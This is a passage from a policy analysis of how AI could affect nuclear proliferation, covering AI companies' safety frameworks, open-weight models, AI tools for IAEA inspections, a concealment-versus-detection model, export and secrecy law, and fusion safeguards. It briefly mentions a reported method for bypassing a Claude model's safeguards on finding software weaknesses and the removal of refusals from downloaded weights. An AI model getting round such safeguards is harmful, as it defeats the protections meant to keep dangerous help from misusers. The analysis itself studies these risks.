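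Anthropic gives two reasons for this choice. AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to assess, and faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner. Both reasons are fair, but they make AI research an early warning for nuclear work only if abilities in the two fields rise together, which they may not. Software gives quick feedback, while a reactor or a fusion experiment can take years to show whether an idea was right. A model could therefore automate AI research long before it sped up a reactor project, and the warning would come too early. The warning could come too late in narrow areas such as capsule design, where an agent with access to the right simulation code could speed up work well before models replaced Anthropic's own staff.

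An uplift trial could test some of this work directly, using a harmless reactor or fusion design problem rather than anything close to weapon design. Repeating the trial with each major model would show whether nuclear research was speeding up.

### Google's framework, and the problem of states

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is the only one of the three main frameworks with a threshold that explicitly includes nuclear threats. A model reaches this threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm, compared with what they could do without generative AI. Google has also added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe.

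| Company | Main framework | Treatment of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, under revision | A research category, with no threshold |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | No weapons threshold; weapons development is an example under automated research |
| Google | April 2026 | Part of a combined threshold with chemical, biological and radiological threats |

Because Google's threshold combines several threats, a model could cross it through skill in biology alone, and the public would learn nothing about its nuclear ability. The threshold's reference to low to medium resources is a larger problem, because AI would probably help most in a state that already has a fuel cycle, and such a state hardly fits that description.

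This also affects how well companies guard their models against theft. For models at this threshold, Google recommends moderately strong security, partly because it thinks the people who would gain most are unlikely to be capable of stealing a model. That reasoning fits a terrorist cell interested in biology, but in the nuclear case the users who would gain most are governments, whose intelligence services are more likely to be able to steal one.

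Anthropic's security has a similar limit. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state from the threats its security standard for advanced models must withstand. Its 2026 policy recommends much tighter security for models that can automate research, but the company says it cannot promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone. A state that stole a model could use it without any monitoring by the provider.

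A written nuclear threshold does not prove that a company's controls are good, either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks and measure only written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. Still, they suggest that the AI industry is far from meeting standards that are routine for nuclear operators.

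### Open-weight models and physics codes

Developer controls work best when people use a model through the company's own service, where the company can read requests, refuse to answer, and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Once someone runs such a model on a private computer, the developer cannot monitor the conversations or withdraw the model.

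A downloaded model includes any refusals that the developer trained into it, but Google warns that releasing a model's weights may allow users to remove its protections. A classifier like Anthropic's gives even less protection on a downloaded model, because it would run only if the user chose to run it.

The developer's main chance to act is therefore before release, when it can test the model, leave sensitive documents out of the training data, or keep the weights private. Leaving out documents works better for specific secrets than for general physics, which a model needs for ordinary scientific work. Google's framework lets the company release the weights of a model that has crossed the threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

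Open-weight models also limit what controls on other models can achieve. If downloadable models reach a certain level of nuclear skill a year after the best private ones, controls on the private ones delay access to that skill by about a year. The delay could be valuable if governments used it to secure nuclear material. Standards could also fall to those of the least careful developer. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can already do. If an equally capable model with few protections is available, Google may conclude that its own would add little risk. Even if each release adds little risk, the total can keep growing.

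AI companies have even less control over specialised physics codes. A reactor simulation or surrogate model runs on the user's own machine and involves no conversation for a company to monitor. Whether a weapons programme can get a sensitive code depends on the laboratory that owns it and the government that controls its export.

AI agents change this slightly, because when a researcher uses Claude or GPT to run a simulation, the provider may see the instructions, the inputs and some of the results. In principle, it could notice if a supposed fusion study had turned into weapons work. But the inputs may be little more than lists of densities, temperatures and dimensions, and recognising a weapon in them would take a specialist who knew both the code and the classified physics. AI companies generally don't have such specialists, though NNSA does.

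## Does AI help those hiding a weapons programme more than those looking for it?

AI already saves inspectors time at plants that states have declared. There is no published evidence that it has helped a state hide a weapons programme, or that it has led inspectors to a secret plant. The balance could still shift towards the hiders, because AI companies improve their products every few months while inspection agencies adopt new tools slowly. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this competition. In its three basic scenarios, the hiders overtake the inspectors within seven years, but that result depends heavily on numbers the researchers had to assume.

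### Reviewing camera footage

Cameras at nuclear plants record far more footage than inspectors can watch closely. The IAEA's usual software flags movement, but most movement in a power station is innocent. A newer approach is to train a neural network to recognise what inspectors care about, such as the casks that carry used fuel from a cooling pond to dry storage.

The IAEA has been working for at least five years on AI that reviews surveillance images. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*, reported a precision score of 92.9% for finding casks in a set of 475 images. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, found a later version far more accurate than motion detection at Canadian-type reactors. The later system analyses images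 as they arrive, flags possible cask movements and starts a draft report, which an inspector then checks. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised this kind of analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

The clearest measured saving comes from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that a new tool cut the number of events needing manual review over six months from 700 to 11.

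That figure measures workload, not how often the tool misses something. The centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but gives no miss rate. As with Anthropic's classifier, it takes many tests to establish a low miss rate. The tool would have to detect every one of about 300 fuel movements to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them.

A model that recognises only casks may also overlook material that leaves in some other way. Sandia National Laboratories developed an alternative and passed it to the IAEA. Shoman (2024), in *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*, describes an algorithm that learns only from footage of normal activity and flags anything different. It needs no examples of theft or diversion, which are rare, but it may raise more false alarms because most unusual events are innocent. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI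 for Safeguards Verification*, lists accuracy and false alarms as the main problems for both video review and AI that checks used fuel.

### Looking for undeclared plants

Cameras and digital twins can help inspectors only at plants they know about. To find a secret plant, analysts have to combine evidence from satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and news reports. In 2025 the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua. It also uses machine learning to gather and sort public information, which analysts then check. The IAEA says this has made the work more efficient and effective, but does not say by how much.

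Allison and Herzog report that national intelligence agencies look for illicit purchases with software that finds patterns in trade, financial and shipping records. They also describe promising early work that combines AI with heat-sensing satellites. The software cannot yet find nuclear sites reliably by itself because states deliberately disguise them.

The results so far are mixed. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery cites a trial in which machine learning searched news articles for signs of proliferation and failed to spot known risks. Secret plants are also extremely rare. If software checked 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to investigate about 1,000 false leads to find one real plant.

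AI can also help a state mislead inspectors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* warns of AI-generated false information and manipulated satellite images. This risk makes it more valuable for inspectors to collect their own evidence, such as environmental samples or readings from the antineutrino detectors proposed for fusion plants.

### Findings that nobody can explain

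Suppose a program gives a factory a high suspicion score based on import records, satellite images and news reports. Other governments would want to know what the factory had done, and the accused state would say the software was wrong. If the program is a large neural network, even its developers may be unable to say which evidence produced the score.

Global Security Review reports that states have been reluctant to let the IAEA use public data or "black box" algorithms, and warns that an unexplained alarm could cause a crisis of legitimacy for safeguards. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 outside experts, concludes that AI can help to rank information and review footage but cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. It suggests smaller, more transparent models for some tasks, and systems that cite the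 documents behind their answers.

The workshop report also says that AI "does not reason", which is hard to defend now that models prove major theorems. But evidence that others can check will still be necessary, however good the models become.

Camera footage can easily meet this need because inspectors can watch the flagged clip and show it to others, but it is much harder to meet with a score built from thousands of weak clues. Such a score is probably most useful for deciding where inspectors should collect a sample or visit a site. A lead is less useful in a country without an Additional Protocol, where the agency may have no practical way to follow it up.

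### How Allison and Herzog's model works

The model compares two made-up indices. *P*(*t*) measures how well a state can hide a weapons programme in year *t*, and *D*(*t*) measures how well the rest of the world can find one. Concealment improves along an S-curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis, as they did after the discoveries in Iraq.

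| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| *P*(0) | Concealment at the start, in 2025 | 20 |
| *P*max | Ceiling on concealment | 120 |
| *g* | Growth rate of concealment | 0.23 a year |
| *D*(*t*) | Detection | 50, rising to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7 |
| κ | How sharply the chance of detection responds to the gap | 0.4 |
| θ | Shift in the gap at which detection becomes difficult | 0 |
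| π₀ | Lowest possible chance of detection | 10% |
| λ | Secret attempts a year, worldwide | 0.05 |

With these values, concealment follows

*P*(*t*) = 120 ÷ [1 + 5 exp(−0.23*t*)]

where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The 5 makes the curve start at 20. The gap between the indices is *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), which starts at −30, and it sets the chance that an attempt is detected:

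chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ [1 + exp(0.4 × gap)]

An earlier formula in the paper reverses the sign in front of the gap, which would mean programmes become easier to find as concealment improves. The version here matches the paper's argument and results.

The chance of detection falls steeply when the indices are close, from about 89% when concealment is five points behind detection to 21% when it is five points ahead. In the baseline, concealment reaches 55 and overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. The upgrade in year 7 raises detection to 59, but concealment is at 60 by then.

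To get the expected number of undetected attempts, Allison and Herzog multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Before the indices cross, almost every attempt is caught, and afterwards about 90% escape, so

0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − 6.3) ≈ 0.17

The paper also gives a rate of 0.17 undetected secret programmes a decade, while solving the equations in full gives about 0.16. At the paper's rate, one secret programme would escape detection about every 60 years.

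### Faster AI and bolder states

Allison and Herzog call the baseline "Limited AI". In two other scenarios, "Disruptive AI" and "Transformative AI", concealment improves faster. They then add opportunism, meaning that more states try to build weapons in secret once hiding looks easy. The rate of attempts becomes

λ = 0.05 × {1 + 3 ÷ [1 + exp(−0.1 × (gap − 40))]}

When concealment is 40 points ahead, attempts are two and a half times as frequent as at the start. With a much larger lead, they approach four times the original rate.

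The last column of the table adds heavy investment in detection, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot". It raises detection by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 more in each of years 3 and 6. It also makes the chance of detection more sensitive to the gap.

| Scenario | Growth rate | Year concealment overtakes | Undetected attempts in ten years | With opportunism | With opportunism and heavy investment |
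|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog convert these numbers into the chance of at least one undetected programme in the decade, which is 1 − exp(−*R*) for an expected number *R*. This is 16% in the baseline, 76% for Transformative AI with opportunism and 59% if governments also invest heavily. (Solving the published equations gives about 1.34 rather than 1.44, which would make the 76% about 74%.)

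They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves moderately. They say that if AI improves very fast, governments should also restrict the technology itself and give states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

The first conclusion is weaker than it appears in the table. With heavy investment and Limited AI, the risk over the decade is almost zero because concealment stays behind detection throughout. But concealment would overtake detection about four months after the decade ends. Over 15 years with no further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.21. In this model, investment in detection delays the point at which concealment overtakes it, and governments would have to keep upgrading.

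### Changing one assumption at a time

Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not a forecast. They published an interactive version so readers can try other values. The next table uses their equations without opportunism and changes one baseline assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Year concealment overtakes | Undetected attempts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
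| None | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Concealment starts at 10 | 10.3 | 0.006 |
| Concealment starts at 14 | 8.7 | 0.06 |
| Concealment starts at 45 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Concealment grows half as fast | 13.7 | About 0 |
| Ceiling on concealment is 60 | 20.7 | 0.002 |
| Detection is 10 points lower throughout | 4.8 | 0.24 |

The results depend heavily on the starting values. Allison and Herzog say that their results are stable when the initial gap changes by up to 20%, but starting concealment at 14 instead of 20 widens the gap by 20% and cuts the risk by more than half. It is also unclear whether 20 is the right starting value. It implies that the world would catch more than 99.99% of secret attempts today, although Allison and Herzog took an IAEA detection target of about 90% as their guide. Starting concealment at 45 gives a detection chance of roughly 90% and more than doubles the risk.

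Neither index can be measured, so evidence cannot settle which starting value is right. The rate of attempts is also a guess. Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme. They compare this with the number of programmes discovered since 1991, but that count omits undiscovered programmes.

The growth rates are the weakest part of the model. The rate for Disruptive AI is based partly on the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, and the rate for Transformative AI on an estimate that some AI abilities double every seven months. These figures describe general progress in AI, while *P* is supposed to measure how well a state can hide a weapons programme, including the production of fissile material. An AI system's improvement at mathematics does not make an enrichment plant correspondingly harder to detect. Montgomery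 similarly points out that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges.

Allison and Herzog include a ceiling on concealment because they accept that physical limits matter. But they tested ceilings only between 100 and 140, far above the level of 59 that detection reaches in the baseline. If physical traces kept concealment below 40, even Transformative AI would produce only about 0.001 undetected attempts in ten years. Whether the ceiling is above or below the level of detection therefore matters more than how fast AI improves.

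Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. For example, detection never gets worse in the model, but inspectors can lose access, as they did in Iran, and no improvement in software would make up for that loss.

The model is also too pessimistic because it includes only one chance to detect each attempt. A secret programme usually lasts for years. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding it each year, they would find a five-year programme about 41% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a plant that escapes notice one year may escape for the same reason the next.

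### Montgomery's case for a small effect

Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College in the United States, expects new technologies to have little net effect on proliferation. A state has to obtain a technology, learn to use it and fit it into an existing programme, and other governments can respond at any point. Earlier waves of new technology did not lead to runaway proliferation, partly because states struggled with these steps and partly because discoveries of secret programmes led to tighter controls.

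Montgomery's main example is the A.Q. Khan network. Khan's stolen plans were incomplete, and they described a complicated centrifuge that its European developers had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge from these plans, while countries that designed simpler machines themselves took two years on average. Because Khan's customers used the same kinds of parts, intelligence agencies could also follow the shipments. In 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a ship and intercepted it. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation overall.

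That goes too far as a general rule. Pakistan did build nuclear weapons, and Montgomery accepts that Khan's technology probably helped North Korea enlarge its stockpile, though North Korea's first test used plutonium. Still, the example shows that getting a technology does not mean being able to use it well.

Allison and Herzog reply that AI is easier to adopt than centrifuges because it is a finished commercial product that many people already know how to use. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations. Their argument is convincing for design and calculation, since an engineer can start using a chatbot immediately. It is less convincing for producing nuclear material, where the state still needs parts, a working plant and staff with tacit knowledge. Adopting AI also involves no shipments for intelligence agencies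 to track.

Montgomery's barriers slow down inspectors as well. The IAEA and its partners had promising results with cask recognition in 2021, but by mid-2025 the agency had authorised the technology at only seven facilities. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists AI tools among the capabilities the agency is seeking resources for. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* says the treaty's members have paid little attention to how new technology could support nonproliferation. This evidence fits Allison and Herzog's assumption that detection improves in steps, which has better support than their assumption that concealment improves smoothly.

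### What the model supports

The model supports the claim that if AI makes secret programmes steadily harder to find while detection improves only now and then, the risk can rise quickly once concealment catches up, so governments should upgrade detection before that happens. The figures of 0.17 and 1.44 undetected attempts illustrate this claim and are not estimates of how many programmes will go undetected.

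A state that starts from nothing has to hide both the production of fissile material and the weapons work. Suppose it has a 10% chance of hiding the production and a 50% chance of hiding the weapons work, which gives it a 5% chance of hiding both. If AI lets a smaller team do the weapons work and so raises the chance of hiding it to 90%, the overall chance rises only to 9%, because the plant that produces the material is still hard to hide.

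A state that already has enriched uranium or plutonium under safeguards needs to hide only the weapons work until it is ready to take the material. In this example, AI would raise its chance of keeping that work hidden until then from 50% to 90%. The IAEA might see nothing wrong until the material moved, and how much warning other governments got would depend on how quickly inspectors noticed it was gone.

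## Which rules already cover AI-assisted nuclear research, and what changes are proposed?

The main nuclear rules predate modern AI, and they cover a project that uses AI only if they would cover the same project without it. Safeguards apply to nuclear material, export controls to transfers abroad, and secrecy law to information on certain subjects. The two large gaps are that safeguards mostly do not cover fusion plants and that no inspectors routinely look for research on weapon design. Newer AI laws list nuclear weapons as a risk but cover only the largest general-purpose models.

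### IAEA safeguards and fusion

A fusion plant that runs as intended uses no uranium, plutonium or thorium as fuel, so the IAEA has no nuclear material to account for. Lashanlo points out that international safeguards do not cover tritium that a country breeds purely for its own fusion programme.

The NPT's negotiators left fusion out on purpose. Hua and colleagues quote the US ambassador to the United Nations, who said in May 1968 that "controlled thermonuclear fusion technology will not be affected by the treaty". Germany and Japan recorded the same understanding.

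IAEA safeguards can still apply to part of a fusion plant. Some plants may store tritium in beds of uranium metal, which absorbs it. A non-nuclear-weapon state would have to declare that uranium because it is nuclear material, although Hua and colleagues note that other metals can also store tritium.

The Additional Protocol also lets inspectors take environmental samples at any location the IAEA names, including a fusion plant. But the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) allows the agency to ask for this only to resolve a question or inconsistency in what the state has declared, and the agency normally has to let the state explain first. It cannot visit a plant regularly just because someone could misuse it.

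### Does AI work count as fuel-cycle research?

The Additional Protocol also asks states about research that involves no nuclear material, which makes it the part of the safeguards system most likely to reach AI work. It defines fuel-cycle research as activities "specifically related to any process or system development aspect of" any of the following:

- converting or enriching nuclear material
- making nuclear fuel
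- reactors, and critical facilities, which are small assemblies for studying chain reactions
- reprocessing
- processing waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233

The definition leaves out "activities related to theoretical or basic scientific research", along with work on medical isotopes, environmental effects and better maintenance.

The line between theory and development is harder to draw when one AI agent does both in a single run. A physicist who studies how gas flows in a spinning cylinder is doing theory, and an engineer who uses the results to choose a centrifuge's dimensions is doing development. Because the definition refers to developing a process or system, an AI search for a better centrifuge design should count as development even if nobody builds the centrifuge, but a general study of how isotopes separate probably would not.

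It also matters who pays. A state must declare fuel-cycle research that it funds, specifically authorises or controls. For other research, it must only make "every reasonable effort", and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the kind of waste listed above. On a plain reading, the clause would apply like this in a non-nuclear-weapon state that has a protocol in force:

| AI project | Must the state declare it? |
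|---|---|
| A state laboratory trains a model to design reactor cores | Yes |
| A start-up does the same with its own money | No, unless the state specifically authorised it |
| A private company uses AI to improve an enrichment process | The state must make every reasonable effort |
| A university builds a surrogate model of a fusion plasma | No |
| A team uses AI to simulate a nuclear weapon | No |

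The missing start-up matters little, since a better reactor design brings nobody much closer to fissile material. The last row is more serious. The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear weapons, but the protocol's list covers only the fuel cycle, so this clause does not require a state to report research on weapon design. In a state that already has fissile material, AI would probably help most with this research.

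Inspectors would not learn much about an AI project from a declaration. The state gives a general description and a location, and updates them once a year. If inspectors follow up, they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, and examine production and shipping records. These methods suit a workshop but cannot show what a neural network has learned. Inspectors could use other methods, such as examining the model itself, only if the IAEA's Board of Governors had approved them.

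The clause is weaker still in the countries that do much of this research. The five nuclear-weapon states chose which parts of the protocol to accept. An earlier text of Britain's protocol, published by the UK government, covers research only if it is for, with or otherwise relevant to a non-nuclear-weapon state. An American or British laboratory could therefore use AI throughout its reactor research without the IAEA hearing of it. That does little harm by itself, since these countries already have nuclear weapons, but it means the agency learns little about methods that may later spread.

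### Export controls on nuclear technology

Export controls cover more of the use of AI in nuclear research because they apply to knowledge and software as well as materials. Many governments base their controls on two lists kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. The Trigger List covers items made especially for producing or processing fissile material, such as reactors and centrifuge parts, and buyers must accept safeguards to get them. Its reactor entry specifically excludes fusion, but the dual-use list includes tritium and enriched lithium.

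Three US agencies share responsibility for nuclear export controls, as Hua and colleagues described in 2022. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and nuclear material, the Department of Energy controls nuclear know-how under 10 CFR Part 810, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods.

Part 810 covers assistance as well as documents. An American engineer who advises a foreign enrichment plant may need the department's permission, even if all the equipment comes from elsewhere. Sharing a model trained on private data from an American enrichment plant could transfer the same know-how, so a company would probably need permission for that too. The regulation exempts public information and the results of fundamental research, so most published fusion models would be exempt.

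Simulation codes are also subject to export controls. The Commerce Department's list includes software that models neutrons, radiation and the movement of dense matter, including MCNP, a Los Alamos program that tracks particles through materials. A surrogate model that does the same calculation would plausibly belong in the same category. A separate rule prohibits exporting any technology that helps with nuclear weapons research or design, whether or not it is listed.

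These rules are hard to apply to chatbots. Current models can probably generate controlled technical information, according to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, but governments wrote the rules for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. Unlike an engineering firm, which knows which foreign plant it is advising, an AI provider may know only a user's email address. The user can also get the same advice in many small pieces, each of which would look harmless to an export official.

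### Secrecy law and AI-written text

The Atomic Energy Act defines a category of secret nuclear information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing fissile material, and on using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Taken literally, this definition would include a weapon design that an AI agent worked out from public physics alone.

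The US government has applied the law to people outside its programmes before. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer had based on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for several months. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the higher courts never decided whether it could suppress ideas that someone had developed independently. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser enrichment method developed by an Australian company, Silex.

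An AI company would be harder to hold responsible than a magazine, because its model can generate text that nobody at the company sees, whereas an editor reads an article before printing it. The act's main penalties for passing on Restricted Data apply to people who intend to harm the United States or help another country, or who have reason to believe the data will be used that way. A company that did not know what its model had generated would probably not meet that test. The case against it would be stronger if NNSA had already warned the company that the model was producing dangerous answers.

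The law also does little to control models that run abroad. If someone in another country used an open-weight model on a private computer to produce a sensitive design, American officials would probably never find out, and they would have little power to act if they did.

### AI laws that name nuclear risk

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess whether their most capable models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The code's description of this risk includes acquiring weapons materials as well as designing weapons, so it could cover help with enrichment.

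California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. These risks include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a nuclear weapon. Anthropic probably has a separate compliance framework because of duties like these.

Both laws leave out the specialised models that nuclear researchers use. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model falls under its strictest rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Training a network to control a tokamak takes a tiny fraction of that. Leaving out plasma-control models is sensible, but a small model trained on a sensitive weapons code could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on the internet.

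California's definition also fits terrorism better than the spread of weapons to states. It concerns a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If a government used a model to build a bomb and then stored it, such an incident might never happen. Both laws also leave companies to decide how much nuclear ability is too much.

### The June 2026 directive on Claude

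The United States briefly went much further by restricting particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

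Neither published explanation mentions nuclear weapons. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be about a method for bypassing the protections that stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. The company said the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

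Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department withdrew the order on 30 June. The models had been offline for 18 days, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The episode still matters for nuclear research because the government could try the same thing on nuclear grounds. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The government would not need to put the model on a public list first.

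Whether such an order would be lawful depends on what counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Claude user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

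The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. According to Harvard Law Review, this reply is unconvincing because export rules do not treat handing over a finished program as a release of its source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

Another legal theory suits nuclear questions better. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. The letter to Anthropic did not rely on this theory, but a detailed answer about building a centrifuge part would fit it well. A rule based on answers would also leave the rest of the model available, though the provider would have to recognise such answers and would again face the problem of false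 alarms.

Critics also objected to how the government acted. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter". In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the law requires.

A control based on nationality would be especially burdensome for fusion, one of the most international fields of science. ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France, involves 35 countries. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies would have to check everyone who could access a controlled model, including through software that has the model built in. A fusion laboratory would have to do the same for its visiting scientists and students.

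### Should safeguards cover fusion plants?

The most developed proposal is to extend safeguards to fusion to address the risk that someone uses a fusion plant to make weapons material. Goldston and Glaser have argued for this for years. Lashanlo proposes that the IAEA inspect large fusion plants and their tritium production, that governments track tritium and lithium-6, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the United States update their export lists. She suggests using ITER to test inspection methods, and warns that overly strict controls could hold back research and trade.

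Hua and colleagues prefer export controls. They argue that including fusion would mean amending the NPT, which they rightly consider probably infeasible. An amendment needs the support of a majority of treaty members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's Board, and then binds only the states that ratify it.

However, the Additional Protocol offers some easier ways to give inspectors access:

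- A state can invite the agency to places that the protocol doesn't otherwise cover. A country selling a fusion plant could make such an invitation a condition of sale.
- The Board can change the protocol's lists of activities and equipment, and a change takes effect after four months. If it added the manufacture of fusion blankets, states with a protocol would have to say where they make them and on what scale.

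The Board could also try to classify tritium as nuclear material. But under the protocol this would bind only states that accepted it, so the countries of most concern could refuse.

None of these steps would amount to full safeguards. A state can withdraw an invitation, and a list of blanket factories does not show what happens inside a power station. But the steps would give inspectors some experience before fusion plants become common.

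Export controls work when a country buys a plant or its key parts from abroad, but have much less effect when it builds them itself. If AI helps more countries design their own fusion plants, fewer will depend on foreign suppliers, and export controls will lose influence over the countries that have advanced furthest. Safeguards are the better long-term answer because they apply wherever the equipment comes from, but export controls are still needed in the meantime for lithium-6, tritium and blanket technology.

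Safeguards need not burden research much, because a threshold of a few megawatts of average fusion power would exempt nearly every experiment and still cover power stations. Hua and colleagues cite an estimate that a fusion machine surrounded by uranium could make at most about 2.85 kilograms of plutonium for each megawatt of fusion power sustained for a year. Making 8 kilograms a year would therefore take nearly 3 megawatts running continuously. A thousand bursts of 100 megajoules each, the size that Pacific Fusion plans, add up to about 0.003 megawatt-years and could produce no more than about 9 grams.

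The IAEA would bear a larger cost. If inspectors visited each plant monthly, the ten commercial plants that Ward and colleagues imagine for 2050 would need 120 visits a year, 4% of the nearly 3,000 field verifications the agency made in 2025. A hundred plants in 2060 would need 1,200 visits, or 40%. Cameras and antineutrino detectors could reduce the number of visits, but member states would have to pay for them.

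American and British law treats fusion plants more like other industrial sites than like fission reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2023 to regulate fusion machines much as it regulates particle accelerators, and Congress wrote that approach into law in 2024. Britain's Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from the licence that fission plants need. These are reasonable decisions about accidents and radiation, but they do not settle whether the IAEA should inspect a plant sold to another country. Governments could keep the lighter safety rules and still require inspections.

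### Limiting access to models, codes and computers

Another group of proposals would restrict who can use sensitive AI tools, mainly to stop the spread of weapons knowledge. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) suggests that AI companies sort a model's answers into risk categories and release sensitive ones only to users with verified credentials, such as a post at a recognised institution.

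Verifying researchers' credentials could help nuclear researchers a good deal. A fusion scientist, for example, could ask about capsule physics without repeated refusals. In the worst case consistent with Anthropic's test results, its classifier would wrongly flag about 37,000 of a million nuclear conversations. If nine in ten of those came from researchers with verified credentials, the company could let them through, leaving about 3,700 wrongly flagged.

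But credentials are much better at stopping an amateur than a government. Iraq's weapons scientists worked for the state, which could have vouched for every one of them. A company could accept credentials only from certain countries, but that would shut out honest researchers elsewhere and be in tension with the NPT's promise of access to peaceful technology. Verified access makes sense for stopping small groups and reducing false alarms, but it would not prevent misuse by governments, which is the most important risk.

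It also cannot control models that people download. Lawfare, a national security law site, reports that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order against Claude, promising access without borders. Lawfare considers this a response to the order. Z.ai must have built most of the model beforehand, so the order probably affected the timing and advertising more than the technology. Still, customers who lost Claude had an alternative. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Such chokepoints exist for enrichment equipment but not for a file that anyone can copy.

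Specialised codes are easier to protect, because a laboratory knows which codes it owns and who it has given them to. It would be sensible to control a surrogate model as strictly as the code or secret data used to produce it, until an expert has checked what it reveals. This would protect weapons knowledge that secrecy law already covers, and laboratories and export officials could enforce it with their existing powers. Researchers would wait longer to share some models, and a few could never publish theirs. Models trained on ordinary tokamak data could remain open.

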